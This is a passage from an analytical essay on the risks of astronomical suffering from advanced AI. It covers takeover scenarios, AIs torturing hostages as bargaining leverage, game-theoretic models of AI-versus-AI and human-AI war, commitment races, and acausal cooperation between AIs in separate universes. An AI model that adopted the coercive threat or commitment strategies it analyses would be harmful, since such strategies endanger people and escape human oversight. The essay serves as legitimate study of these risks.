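Daniel replies that mass suffering doesn't require evil intent, since factory farming and most wars have other causes. Almost any ambitious goal requires work and information. If using suffering minds as workers or in simulations were the most efficient way to get either, many goals would lead to suffering, even though few aim at it. Near misses, in which an AI gets a slightly distorted version of human values, are a tiny part of the space of possible goals. But developers aim at human values rather than picking goals at random,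 so their mistakes are more likely to land nearby.

Counting goals is therefore a poor guide to how likely such outcomes are. The probability of suffering workers depends largely on how hard it is to build minds that do the same work without pain, which nobody knows yet. DiGiovanni thinks an s-risk from this cause is unlikely by default if such minds are very easy to build. If they are hard to build, some agents may not care enough to make the effort.

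A cruder objection is that the idea sounds absurd when people can't even travel to Mars. Daniel admits that this was his first reaction. He replies that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can recall an example, and so underestimate events without a precedent. This is a fair warning, but the same habit can also make people overestimate a risk if they have just read a vivid story about it, such as one about tortured uploads, even though the event has never happened.

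### Killing people for their atoms

Turchin leaves indifferent AIs out of his account because they would kill people for their atoms. Keeping a human body alive, in pain or not, takes food, space and energy, and an AI that doesn't care about people has no reason to provide them. A paperclip maker that took over would therefore kill people quickly.

This argument is persuasive about people alive at the time of the takeover, but it doesn't apply to the workers and simulated minds the AI might create afterwards.

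Even the people alive at the time might not all die. A near miss in an AI's values can happen without a reversed sign. The AI might have absorbed enough of its makers' values to want humans to exist, but not enough to care whether they were happy. It could then keep billions of people moderately miserable for as long as its energy lasted.

An AI could also use people as hostages. Turchin accepts that a paperclip maker might threaten to torture people to get resources from a benevolent AI. Under his definitions, an AI with torture as a sub-goal is malevolent, so the same paperclip maker could be indifferent in a universe it had to itself and malevolent after meeting a friendly AI with resources to give. Whether an AI counts as malevolent then depends partly on which other AIs it meets, so estimates of how many malevolent AIs exist can't rely only on how often programmers make sign errors.

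### Whether torture has any use

Turchin has argued elsewhere that an advanced civilisation is unlikely to torture anyone, because torture would be useless to it. He reasons that people torture for pleasure or information only when they don't know a better way to get either, and that an advanced civilisation would know better ways. He adds that humanity has come to care more about other species and minority cultures as it has matured.

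DiGiovanni describes similar grounds for optimism. Health and life satisfaction have improved, many people have extended moral concern to more kinds of beings, and cultivated meat may eventually end the demand for farmed animals. Digital minds may also replace biological ones in the long run, and their makers could design them to be happy. If these trends continue, future people may be willing and able to remove familiar causes of suffering without special effort from us.

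The record on animals is less encouraging. DiGiovanni reports that the number of land animals killed for meat each year rose from at least 10 billion in 1970 to about 70 billion by 2020. Concern for animals grew during the same period, but so did the number of people who could afford meat. Whether future technology reduces suffering will similarly depend on whether painless products are also cheaper or better.

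Better technology would make some kinds of cruelty pointless. An interrogator who could read a prisoner's memories directly would have no need for pain. But no invention could painlessly satisfy a judge who thinks that criminals deserve to suffer. Pain can also be useful for making someone else give way. In Daniel's *Black Mirror* example, Matt wants Greta's obedience, not her suffering. Likewise, a threat to torture people puts pressure on anyone who cares about them. Greater knowledge wouldn't remove that pressure, though it might lead both sides to settle before anyone carried out the threat.

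### Why rational AIs might still fight

Fighting destroys things that both sides could have used, so two rational opponents should be able to find an agreement that each prefers to fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon built a model of war to explain why such opponents sometimes fight anyway. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this model to conflict between humans and AIs, and the model works equally well for conflict between two AIs.

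Suppose that A and B both want resources worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and the fighting costs A an amount a and B an amount b. On average, war is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. Both sides therefore prefer a peaceful division that gives A a share x whenever

p − a < x < p + b.

As long as war uses up resources, some way of dividing them leaves both sides better off than fighting. If A has a 60% chance of winning and each side would use up a tenth of the total resources in a war, any share for A between 50% and 70% is better for both.

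*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton) attributes costly conflict between rational agents to a small number of causes, apart from a few implausible cases. The main ones are private information, an inability to make binding promises, and commitments that clash.

Private information matters because a side that doesn't know its opponent's strength may find it worthwhile to gamble. Suppose, for illustration, that A can demand 50 units out of 100, which B would accept whether weak or strong. A can also demand 80, which a weak B would accept. A strong B would fight, leaving A with only 20. If q is A's estimate of the probability that B is weak, demanding 80 gives A an average of

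80q + 20(1 − q) = 20 + 60q,

which is more than 50 whenever q is greater than one half. An A that is 70% sure of B's weakness will therefore demand 80 and accept a 30% risk of war. A has made no error, and war breaks out anyway if B turns out to be strong.

A strong B could avoid this by proving its strength. In some situations, everyone discloses their strength when proof is possible. The strongest reveal theirs first, the next strongest follow because silence would make them look weaker than they are, and so on. But B's proof might expose a secret weapon or a weakness that A could exploit. Clifton suggests that AIs could solve this by making copies of themselves that inspect one another and report only what the two sides need to reach an agreement.

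A second difficulty remains even if both sides know everything about each other. Suppose that A would win a war today with probability 0.7, but B is growing stronger, and next year A's chance will be 0.3. Each side again loses 0.1 by fighting. A can expect 0.6 from fighting now, while next year B will concede no more than 0.4. B would gladly promise A a permanent share of 0.6, since a war now would leave B with 0.2. But nothing would force B to keep that promise once it is stronger, so A attacks now.

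Goldstein thinks this problem would be severe between humans and AIs, because AI abilities grow with data and computing power, sometimes jump unexpectedly, and might increase still faster once AIs improve themselves. He also expects such a war to be hard to limit. Human enemies can agree to spare each other's cities or treat prisoners decently because each side has cities and soldiers to protect, but AIs may have neither. Goldstein restricts his argument to AIs of roughly human-level power, since a much stronger party could win with almost no losses. The model therefore applies more to superintelligent AIs facing each other than to one facing humanity.

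AIs might be better than governments at making binding promises. Clifton describes a "value handshake", in which two AIs jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. But an AI that stopped to build such a successor might fall behind a less careful rival. Early AIs might also learn to start destructive conflicts before they learn to inspect or redesign one another. Even very advanced civilisations might be too complicated to check, if finding out how willing they were to fight required simulations that used a lot of computing power.

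Binding promises can also cause a conflict. Suppose that two AIs must divide 100 units, and each can commit itself to demanding either 40 or 60. If both demand 40, they share the remaining 20 and get 50 each. If one demands 60 and the other 40, each gets what it asked for. If both demand 60, they fight and get nothing. An AI that thinks its opponent will demand 40 with probability q expects 60q from the higher demand and

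50q + 40(1 − q) = 40 + 10q

from the lower one. The higher demand is better whenever q is greater than 0.8. If each AI is 90% confident that the other will be modest, both will demand 60 and both will lose everything.

Each side can also gain by committing first. If one AI proves that it has irrevocably committed to demanding 60, the other's best response is to ask for 40. An AI that expects this has a reason to commit quickly, perhaps before it has thought the matter through or learned what its opponent has already committed to. This is a commitment race, and making commitments more credible doesn't end it. Clifton warns that greater credibility could even lead to more fighting, because it could encourage agents to commit to carrying out more threats.

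Such conflicts are a central concern of the Center on Long-Term Risk, and its 2020 research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, still influences its priorities. The Center now studies safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the parties' bargaining strategies that leave everyone better off whatever their original strategies were. For example, two AIs might keep their demands but agree in advance to renegotiate if the demands clashed. The Center accepts that AIs might not adopt such changes. An agent might expect to do better by opting out, partly because the changes can encourage higher demands. The parties may also have to choose between several improvements.

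The conflicts discussed so far are ones both sides would rather avoid, but some agents might not want to avoid conflict. A spiteful agent gains from its opponent's losses, and an unforgiving one would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept a settlement it dislikes. Clifton considers the extreme cases, where an agent loses nothing overall by fighting, quite unlikely. Milder spite is more plausible and still makes fighting more likely, because the opponent's losses partly make up for the agent's own. An AI rewarded in training for outscoring its opponents may learn to give up one point to make a rival lose three.

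These arguments make it hard to claim that rational AIs would never fight, but they don't show how often fights would happen. A war between AIs would also not necessarily be an s-risk. If two paperclip makers threatened each other, they would threaten to destroy paperclips, since neither would give up anything to prevent torture. A threat to cause suffering needs a target that cares about suffering, such as a human government, a friendly AI or a nearly friendly one. The threat also has to fail, because if the target gives in, it loses resources but nobody is tortured. The danger is therefore greatest where several AIs of similar power coexist, at least one of them cares about suffering, and their bargaining breaks down.

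### What our own situation tells us

Turchin also argues from the fact that we are not being tortured. He relies on the principle of mediocrity, the idea that we are probably typical observers in a typical world. The argument uses the self-sampling assumption, the rule that one should reason as if one were drawn at random from all observers in a chosen class. If malevolent AIs controlled most observers in the multiverse, a randomly chosen observer would probably be one of their victims. Most people are not in intense pain, so Turchin rules out that 99% of observers are in hell.

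Let h be the share of observers in extreme pain. The probability that a randomly chosen observer is not in extreme pain is then 1 − h. Suppose someone initially considers three values of h equally likely.

| Share of observers in extreme pain (h) | Chance that a random observer is not (1 − h) | Probability of this value after finding oneself not in pain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 33% |
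| 0.000001 | 0.999999 | 66% |

The observation almost eliminates the first possibility but only halves the likelihood of the second relative to the third. The argument therefore leaves open a multiverse in which malevolent AIs hold half of all observers, far from the million-to-one advantage in resources that Turchin attributes to friendly AIs.

Billions of comfortable people provide almost no more evidence than one that such torture is rare across the multiverse. They all live in the same world, so they are not separate random draws. If no malevolent AI has taken over that world, nearly everyone in it will be free from such torture, however common it is elsewhere.

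There is also a problem with who asks the question. A person in unbearable pain is unlikely to be thinking about the principle of mediocrity. Suppose that everyone outside the malevolent AIs' control can consider the question, but only a fraction v of the victims can. The probability that someone who considers it is not a victim is then

(1 − h) / (1 − h + vh).

If one victim in a thousand can think about the question, about 91% of the observers who can think about it are not victims, even when 99% of all observers are. Finding oneself free from pain would then be unsurprising and would hardly count against h = 0.99. Turchin concedes that objections of this type apply. Critics have raised them against the Doomsday argument, which uses our position among all humans ever born to estimate how long humanity will last.

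We also can't use the argument to predict what AI will do on Earth later. If h covers only observers who exist now, our comfort today isn't evidence about what comes later. Including future observers doesn't help much. Whether the future contains 10<sup>20</sup> miserable minds or 10<sup>20</sup> happy ones, someone drawn at random from all of history would almost certainly not be a human living before advanced AI. Our early position is equally surprising in both cases, so it isn't evidence that the happy future is more likely. At most it is evidence against large future populations of any kind, and many philosophers reject even that inference.

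A small share of observers can also be an enormous number of victims. If the multiverse contained 10<sup>40</sup> observers and one in a million was in agony, there would be 10<sup>34</sup> victims, and almost everyone would still find themselves free from agony. So the mediocrity argument, which rests on assumptions that many people dispute, could show that most observers aren't in agony, but it can't rule out an s-risk.

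### Published estimates

There are few published estimates of the probability of s-risks, while extinction has received more attention. Michael Aird built a public database of existential risk estimates, and its introduction refers readers to the general limitations of such estimates.

In 2017, Daniel argued, without giving a figure, that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, because they require only technology that people worried about extinction already expect. Both involve superintelligent AI, and he considered artificial sentience plausible for separate reasons. He therefore put the burden of proof on anyone who worried about extinction from AI but not about s-risks.

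Two outcomes can require the same technology without being equally likely. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI has a 10% chance of taking over and killing everyone. This would lead to astronomical suffering only if digital minds can suffer and the AI creates vast numbers of them in bad conditions. If these conditions had probabilities of 50% and 20%, the probability of astronomical suffering from such a takeover would be 1%, a tenth of the extinction risk. S-risks can also occur when AI obeys people who don't care about its victims. This would raise the total, but whether by enough to support Daniel's comparison is a matter of judgement.

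DiGiovanni, writing for the same organisation some years later, considers the worst s-risks much less likely than human extinction. This doesn't quite contradict Daniel, whose definition of s-risks includes much more than the worst cases. A galaxy in which a small minority of digital workers suffer could count as an s-risk under Daniel's definition and still be far from the worst. Both worked for an organisation that exists to reduce s-risks, so neither is a neutral forecaster.

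The closest recent survey result comes from *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), which asked experts to assume that someone creates the first digital mind in or before 2040, and that it is an AI based on machine learning. They then judged the net welfare of all digital minds ten years after its creation, on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (roughly neutral) to 7 (strongly positive). The median answer was 5.0 and the mean was 4.4, while 20% of the experts expected net negative welfare.

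The 20% figure is the proportion of experts who chose a negative answer, not the probability of an s-risk. An expert who chose a positive answer may still have thought a negative outcome quite possible. The question was also about the balance of happiness and suffering, with no minimum amount. A few thousand miserable programs, with no other digital minds, would make the balance negative without being an s-risk, and the balance could be positive even if a vast number of minds suffered, provided that more were happy. Ten years is probably too short to say much about the settlement of space. The survey does show that a sizeable minority of experts expect digital minds to fare badly on balance, even without assuming an AI takeover.

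Surveys about AI and extinction don't show how likely researchers think astronomical suffering is. Grace and colleagues (2024), whose survey Goldstein cites, asked AI researchers about outcomes "as bad as human extinction". Respondents who feared astronomical suffering could have given the same answer as those who feared a quick death for everyone.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* offers reasons for taking the probability seriously and accepts that nobody can calculate it precisely. Its main argument is that s-risks could come about in many different ways. If digital minds turned out to be impossible, a civilisation could still spread factory farming through space, and a stable tyranny could still oppress its subjects. To avoid an s-risk, humanity has to avoid every one of these outcomes. Ten independent routes with a probability of 1% each would give a total probability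 of

1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup> ≈ 9.6%.

However, the routes are not fully independent, because most of them require a civilisation or an AI that expands far beyond Earth and lasts for a very long time. If all ten depended on something with a probability of only 2%, their total probability couldn't exceed 2%, and adding more routes that depended on the same thing wouldn't raise that limit. The list is therefore more useful for answering someone who dismisses s-risks because of a flaw in one scenario than for estimating how likely s-risks are.

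The essay's other reasons are that the causes are familiar, technology keeps creating new ways to do harm, and future populations could be enormous. In a population that large, a misfortune affecting even a tiny fraction could involve more victims than Earth has ever had. But population size adds more to the severity of an s-risk than to its probability, and treating it as evidence for both would count it twice.

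### Whether small probabilities may be ignored

If s-risks are improbable but immensely bad, multiplying the badness by the probability can still make them seem more important than anything else. Suppose an event has a one in ten billion chance of making 10<sup>20</sup> minds suffer. The expected number of victims is 10<sup>10</sup>, more than the number of people alive today. Someone who accepts this calculation has to care about the event even though it will almost certainly not happen.

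The same reasoning causes a problem in a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks Pascal for 100 dollars and promises to return tomorrow with an infinite amount of money. If Pascal gives any probability above zero to the stranger's honesty, his expected gain is infinite, so he apparently ought to pay. Almost everyone thinks he should keep his money. A finite promise can cause nearly the same problem, because whenever Pascal says the reward is too small to justify the risk, the mugger can offer more.

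One solution is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. The Center for Reducing Suffering points out that any cut-off, whether one in a million or one in a trillion, seems arbitrary. The probability of an event also depends on how narrowly one describes it. A 1% risk of astronomical suffering can be divided into a billion detailed scenarios, each with a probability of one in a hundred billion. A person who ignored each scenario as too improbable would ignore the entire 1% risk. A sensible cut-off would have to apply to the whole class of outcomes, which is why it matters that s-risks could come about in several ways.

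Daniel denies that concern about s-risks is a form of Pascal's wager, the argument that one should obey religious commands because hell would be so terrible if it existed. He says Pascal relied on one arbitrarily chosen set of ancient books, which gives no reason to think one kind of hell more probable than another. A different god might punish the conduct that Pascal's god rewards. But Daniel thinks one can use scientific theories and general knowledge to judge which futures involving s-risks are more likely. The probabilities would be very uncertain, but they wouldn't cancel out, and they might not be tiny.

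This reply works better for some s-risks than for others. Factory farming already exists, and worrying that something similar could happen to digital workers requires no exotic reasoning. Turchin discusses an AI that tortures people forever and keeps upgrading their minds so that they can feel more pain, which is much harder to support with evidence. He observes that many people consider this worse than extinction even if its probability is extremely small. If the torture never ended, the expected suffering would be infinite at any probability above zero, so we could no longer use it to distinguish a likely danger from a far-fetched one. Endless happiness is also possible, and would have infinite positive expected value.

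A person deciding what to do must also consider how likely they are to make a difference. Even if s-risks had a probability of 1%, one researcher's career might reduce it by only one part in a trillion. Extinction-risk research and voting in a large election raise the same problem, yet many people consider both worthwhile. Someone who never acts on a tiny chance of success would have to give up both. But a person can consistently think that s-risks are too likely to ignore and that a particular plan to prevent them has too little chance of working.

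Turchin can't use a probability cut-off to dismiss malevolent AIs, because he assumes that everything possible exists somewhere. Under that assumption, an outcome with a probability of one in a trillion does happen in about one universe in a trillion, to people who are as real as we are.

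## How AIs in separate universes could cooperate without contact

Turchin's coalition needs other universes with friendly AIs. Each AI also needs a reason to do its share of a common task when no other member can request, check or reward its work.

### Which multiverse the coalition needs

The most modest kind of multiverse is a single, very large space. Light has had a finite time to travel since the Big Bang, so we can see only a limited region, and nothing suggests that space stops at its edge. Measurements of the geometry of space fit an infinite universe, though they also fit a finite one much larger than the part we see. If the arrangement of matter varies at random from place to place, an infinite universe would contain every arrangement that physics allows, including civilisations almost identical to ours.

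Many cosmologists think that space expanded extremely fast in its first moments, a process called inflation. In some versions of the theory, inflation never ends everywhere at once and keeps producing new regions, perhaps with different physical constants. The indirect evidence for early inflation is fairly good, but it doesn't show that inflation continues elsewhere.

Another kind of multiverse comes from quantum mechanics. According to the many-worlds interpretation, which the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, every possible result of a quantum measurement occurs, each in its own branch of reality. In this view, the branches then have practically no effect on one another. Other interpretations explain the same experiments with a single world, and physicists still disagree about which interpretation is right.

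The boldest view is modal realism, Turchin's assumption that everything possible exists. The arguments for it are philosophical, because we could not observe a universe with no connection to ours.

Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argues that we can cooperate with inhabitants of other parts of a large universe. His argument needs only ordinary space, as long as it holds many civilisations. Turchin's argument needs malevolent AIs, their victims and a great many friendly AIs. An infinite universe would contain all of these, as long as physics permits them. Turchin allows that the friendly AIs might be in quantum branches or inflationary regions.

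The coalition's strength depends on how common each kind of AI is, which modal realism leaves open. In an infinite multiverse, even "more common" is hard to define, since there could be infinitely many friendly AIs and infinitely many malevolent ones. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) avoids this difficulty by assuming a finite number of agents, although Treutlein considers an infinite universe the most likely setting for such cooperation.

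The kind of multiverse also affects how much the AIs would know about each other. Two AIs in quantum branches that separated last year would have the same makers and nearly the same code. An AI in a distant region of space would have to infer what other civilisations are like from physics, evolution and game theory.

### A prisoner's dilemma between near-copies

Suppose two AIs, A and B, run almost the same program in universes that can't affect each other. They have different goals, but each cares about what happens in both universes. Each can give up 10 units of its own goal to produce 15 units of the other's. A's results are as follows.

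| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 5 | −10 |
| A defects | 15 | 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B does, A gets 10 more by defecting, and the same is true for B. But each gets 5 if both cooperate and nothing if both defect.

But B runs nearly the same program and faces the same problem, so A's decision is strong evidence about B's. Let p be the probability that B cooperates if A does, and q the probability that B cooperates if A doesn't. Let b be the benefit A receives from B's cooperation and c the cost to A of its own. A can expect pb − c from cooperating and qb from defecting. Cooperating is better when pb − c > qb, or

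(p − q)b > c.

With p = 0.9, q = 0.1, b = 15 and c = 10, the left side is 0.8 × 15 = 12, which is more than 10. A can expect 3.5 units from cooperating and 1.5 from defecting, so it should cooperate. If B were 90% likely to cooperate whatever A did, p − q would be zero and A should defect. A should therefore cooperate only if its own choice makes enough difference to the chance that B will cooperate, however high that chance is. With these payoffs, the difference must be more than two thirds.

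In this example, B benefits A by changing B's own universe in a way that A values, and nothing travels between the universes. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. This person can gain either 1 more unit for that goal or 100 units for people elsewhere who value art, science and happy lives. In another universe, someone who cares mainly about art has more than enough of it and could easily relieve a great deal of suffering. If they reason alike, each has reason to help the other's cause.

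The idea goes back to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who called it superrationality. In one version of his game, 20 people who think alike each choose, without communicating, between giving every other player $2 and taking $5 for themselves. If everyone gives, each player gets $38, and if everyone takes, each gets $5. Giving is worthwhile for a player if it raises each of the other 19 players' chances of giving by d, where 19 × 2 × d > 5. So d must exceed about 13%, far less than the two thirds that A needed with only one partner.

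A player might hope to do even better by reasoning that everyone except him should cooperate. Oesterheld replies that this player's reasons for making himself the exception are not reasons for anyone else. If the others think as he does, each will make an exception of himself, and everyone will defect.

### Why causal decision theory rejects the step

Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses according to what its action would cause. A's choice can't affect B's universe, so a causal decision theorist assigns B's cooperation the same probability, r, whatever A does. Cooperating then yields rb − c and defecting yields rb, so A should defect. Evidential decision theory instead uses the probabilities p and q, because it counts what an action is evidence of as well as what it causes. Under functional decision theory, copies should also cooperate, because A is in effect choosing the output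 of a computation that B runs too.

Philosophers have not settled this dispute. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor put money in one box only if it predicted that you would leave a second box behind. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30% of professional philosophers would take both boxes, as causal decision theory recommends, and about 20% would take only one. Oesterheld finds the arguments against causal decision theory much more convincing.

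Critics of evidential reasoning point to cases where it seems to lead to terrible choices. Suppose a gene makes people both fond of chewing gum and prone to fatal throat abscesses, while chewing gum slightly protects against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die of abscesses. Among the rest, 8% of chewers and 11% of non-chewers do. Everyone is safer chewing gum, but chewing is a sign of having the gene, so someone who reasons evidentially would apparently avoid chewing.

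Oesterheld answers that this correlation comes from a gene that influences people's choices, whereas the correlation between A and B comes from their using the same reasoning. He adds that the gene presumably works through a craving. Someone who decides by thinking about the medical study therefore learns little about their genes from their choice. A causal decision theorist can accept all this and still object that A has no influence over B. So the example doesn't settle which theory is right, but it shows that a correlation found in a population may vanish once people choose for a different reason.

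An AI that followed causal decision theory could still cooperate with some of its counterparts. If it expected to be copied tomorrow, it would commit to cooperating today, because the commitment would cause every copy to cooperate. Under the many-worlds interpretation, the commitment would also bind its counterparts in branches that split off later. It wouldn't bind AIs that already exist in other universes, so a wider coalition depends on which decision theory its members use.

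Such cooperation also depends on the AIs not already knowing what the others will do. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a postal worker with an excellent record of predictions tells each player of Hofstadter's game that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Players who believe this can no longer treat their own cooperation as evidence that the others will cooperate, so they defect. Everyone hears a similar prediction, so nearly everyone defects and the prediction comes true.

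No such messenger could travel between separate universes. But a superintelligent AI might predict the other AIs so well that it learned their choices by reasoning alone, and the same problem would return. The AI could avoid this by following updateless decision theory, under which an agent does what it would have committed to before it had the information. It would then keep cooperating whatever it later predicted.

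### Whether weak correlations are enough

AIs built by different species would probably not be near-copies of each other. Oesterheld accepts that the decisions of any two might be only weakly correlated, and that the decisions of 99.99% of agents in the multiverse might not correlate with ours at all. But he argues that this needn't matter because the multiverse is so large. If one agent's cooperation raises the probability that each of a billion others cooperates by one percentage point, that agent can expect 10 million more of them to cooperate.

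But large numbers can also multiply the cost. Suppose that a billion AIs share A's goal and a billion have another goal, with the same costs and benefits as before. If A cooperates, each AI that shares its goal becomes more likely to cooperate by an amount s, and each of the others by an amount d. Every additional cooperator that shares A's goal gives up 10 units of it, while every additional cooperator with the other goal produces 15 units of A's. Leaving out A's own 10 units, which are negligible on this scale, cooperation helps A's goal only if

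15d > 10s.

The number of AIs cancels out, so whether A should cooperate depends on whether its choice is nearly as good evidence about AIs with other goals as about AIs that share its goal. If A's choice shifts every AI's chance of cooperating by 1%, cooperating benefits A, even though the correlation is weak. If it shifts that chance by 50% for AIs that share A's goal but by only 1% for the others, cooperating leaves A much worse off.

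Oesterheld thinks an AI whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to relieve pain could reason about cooperation in the same way, because a method of making decisions can in principle serve any goal. He accepts that goals and methods may be linked to some extent in practice. Nobody has data on how strong the link would be for AIs trained differently on different planets.

### Sharing a goal and trading between goals

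AIs that share a goal have nothing to trade, since whatever advances the goal benefits them all, but they may need to coordinate. In a puzzle that Oesterheld adapts from Hofstadter, 20 people can each send a telegram, and the senders win a billion dollars each if there are exactly five of them. If everyone follows the same rule and nothing distinguishes one player from another, their best strategy is for each to send with a probability of one quarter, and they succeed about 20% of the time. If each player also has a number from 1 to 20, they can settle on the obvious rule that numbers 1 to 5 send, and they succeed every time. An obvious solution like this is called a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling.

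Coordination on a Schelling point does not require one agent's choice to be evidence about another's. Even an agent that follows causal decision theory will choose the obvious solution if it expects others to and thinks its own part is worth the effort. A coalition of AIs with the same goal could therefore coordinate without that assumption, which is the most disputed step in the argument for cooperation.

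Some goals don't require coordination. An AI that aims to minimize total suffering can relieve suffering in its own universe, and each unit of relief counts the same whatever happens elsewhere. Turchin's rescue plan does require coordination, because a victim's prospects depend on how many relieved copies all the friendly AIs make compared with the number still in pain. The value of one AI's contribution therefore depends on what the others do. Turchin proposes that they divide the work at random.

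Friendly AIs would presumably agree that torture is bad, but they might disagree about how much to give up to stop it, or about which minds can suffer. For example, one friendly AI might be willing to spend 30% of its resources on rescuing victims in other universes, while another would spend 1% and use the rest to give its own population good lives. Both would willingly contribute 1%, so they would only have to coordinate on what each should do with it. To get more than 1% from the second AI, the first would have to offer something in return, such as creating in its own universe some of the happy lives that the second AI values. A coalition against suffering would therefore probably combine coordination with trade, and it would rely more on trade the more it needed from its less committed members.

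### How the gains are divided

These AIs could often trade on many different terms, but they couldn't meet to discuss them. Treutlein still treats the problem as bargaining, because each AI has to work out which agreement the others would settle on. His model specifies the agents, what each can do, how much each values every outcome, and what happens without an agreement, which he calls the disagreement point.

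In his example, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and each can spend on either person's goal. Alice's value is the total spent on her goal. Bob's value has diminishing returns, so if Alice spends x on his goal and he spends y, his value is √(2x) + √(2y). If each spends only on their own goal, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.2. Both can do better by each spending some on the other's goal, because Bob's last few units add little to his own value and would add more to Alice's, while Alice's first unit spent on Bob's goal would add a lot to his.

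The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the outcome that maximises the product of the two gains. If Alice ends with u and Bob with v, this means making

(u − 10)(v − 3.2)

as large as possible. Alice then spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goal, and Bob spends about 3.15 on hers. Alice's value rises to about 11.3 and Bob's to about 3.8.

One advantage of this rule is that it doesn't require comparing Alice's units with Bob's. If Bob measured his value on a scale a hundred times larger, the product would be a hundred times larger for every agreement, so the same one would be chosen. If their values were added instead, the choice would depend on the scale. Oesterheld considers adding the values after adjusting the scales so that each agent's values vary by a similar amount. Treutlein gives a case in which this moves one agent from 0 to −1 and the other from 0 to 3, where 0 is what each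 gets with no agreement, so the first agent would have no reason to join.

Treutlein also proves that, under certain conditions, an agreement wastes possible gains unless all the agents give the goals the same relative weights. Suppose that in A's universe, giving up one unit of A's goal produces three units of B's, while in B's universe, giving up one unit of B's goal produces one unit of A's. If A gives up one unit of its goal and B gives up two units of its own, both goals end up one unit ahead. Gains like these disappear only when the rate of exchange between the goals is the same in both universes.

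The gains also depend on how common an AI thinks other goals are. Treutlein considers two types of agent with equal resources, each of which thinks its own type may be more common than the other. The table, calculated from his formulas, gives the gain from trade as a percentage of what each could achieve alone. In one case, value grows with the square root of the resources spent on a goal. In the other, it grows with the logarithm of those resources, so each tenfold increase adds the same amount of value. The second case also assumes very large resources (10<sup>9</sup> units).

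| Share of other agents believed to have the other goal | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |

With square-root returns, trade is barely worthwhile once each type thinks 90% of the others share its goal, though with logarithmic returns it stays worthwhile at higher percentages. If friendly AIs are as common as Turchin assumes and share a goal, they would have little reason to trade with the few AIs that don't share it.

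AIs in separate universes might also disagree about what is fair. Treutlein suggests that Nash's solution could serve as a Schelling point, because it follows from a few simple principles that other agents are likely to discover. But economists have proposed rival solutions that follow from other plausible principles. Nash's solution also depends on a disagreement point, and Treutlein finds no settled way to choose one for agents that never negotiate.

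Expecting different terms might do less damage here than clashing demands do in a direct conflict. If A and B expect different terms but each still does something for the other's goal, they lose some of the possible gains but may both still be better off than without cooperation. The greater danger is that an AI unsure what terms the others will follow decides that helping them isn't worthwhile.

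### When a coalition holds together

Even if an agreement benefits every member, some may do better by forming a smaller group. Treutlein calls an agreement stable if no group of members could all do better by leaving. Nash's solution doesn't guarantee stability.

In one of his examples, three agents, X, Y and Z, each get 3 if they act alone. Nash's solution gives X and Y 4.33 each and Z 5.67. But X and Y can get 5 each by helping only each other, because Z gains a lot from their help and can do little in return. That outcome is stable, but it leaves Z with the same 3 it would get alone.

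In another example, X and Y get 5 each by acting alone, while Z gets 15, mostly as a by-product of what they do. If X and Y work on a joint project, they get 8 each and Z falls to 5. An agreement that makes nobody worse off must give Z at least 15. To stop X and Y from leaving, it must also give each of them at least 8, but no combination of actions meets both conditions. Treutlein proves that, when agents' values add up across universes, a stable agreement always exists, provided that outsiders don't resort to threats. But the example shows that a stable agreement may leave someone worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

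A coalition against suffering could lose members in the same way. Wealthy AIs that care only moderately about victims elsewhere might cooperate with each other and leave out an AI that cares intensely but has few resources. But Oesterheld argues that excluding others because they have little to offer gives an AI evidence that similar AIs will exclude it when it has little to offer.

He illustrates this with a long line of players who don't know their positions. Each can take $2 or give $5 to the next player, and nobody can repay the player who helped them. A player who gives can expect that the player before them reasoned the same way and gave them $5. This argument fails if the players know their positions. The first player has nobody to receive from and takes the $2, the second player predicts this and does the same, and so on down the line. An AI that knew it was among the most powerful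 in the multiverse would act like the first player, unless it followed updateless decision theory.

Bostrom's 2024 paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* suggests that powerful agents elsewhere, which he calls the cosmic host, may have preferences or agreements that amount to norms for the whole cosmos. It also suggests that we may have moral and prudential reasons to build AI that respects these norms. If they forbade torture, the host could be the coalition Turchin hopes for. But its members might be mostly indifferent AIs, whose norms could just as well protect each member's right to do as it likes in its own universe.

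### Whether friendly AIs would know and care enough

To help an agent in another universe, an AI has to know roughly what that agent wants. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, meaning that leaving out one small part could ruin the result. A mind with every human value except the dislike of boredom might repeat its single best experience forever. If alien values are equally fragile, an AI that tried to promote them from a rough description might produce nothing that any alien wanted.

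Oesterheld thinks Yudkowsky overstates the problem. A future of repetitive happiness would be dull, but much better than one full of suffering. An AI that cooperates across universes also doesn't have to match one species' values exactly. If the values of evolved beings are spread fairly evenly around a common region, a near miss for one species may be exactly what another wants. If they form small, isolated clusters, a near miss may help nobody. The problem is smaller for a coalition against suffering than for one that tries to create good lives, since creatures that evolved to avoid injury probably agree more about the badness of agony than about the value of art. The AIs would still have to decide which alien or digital minds can feel pain.

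To cooperate across universes, an AI must also care about what happens in other universes, and it could be friendly in the ordinary sense without doing so. Oesterheld imagines a species, the Namuhs, who understand this kind of cooperation perfectly but care only about other Namuhs. Their bodies couldn't exist under our laws of physics, so nobody in our universe can do anything they would value. Similarly, an AI that cared only about people in its own universe would gain nothing from events elsewhere, so it would have no reason to join the coalition.

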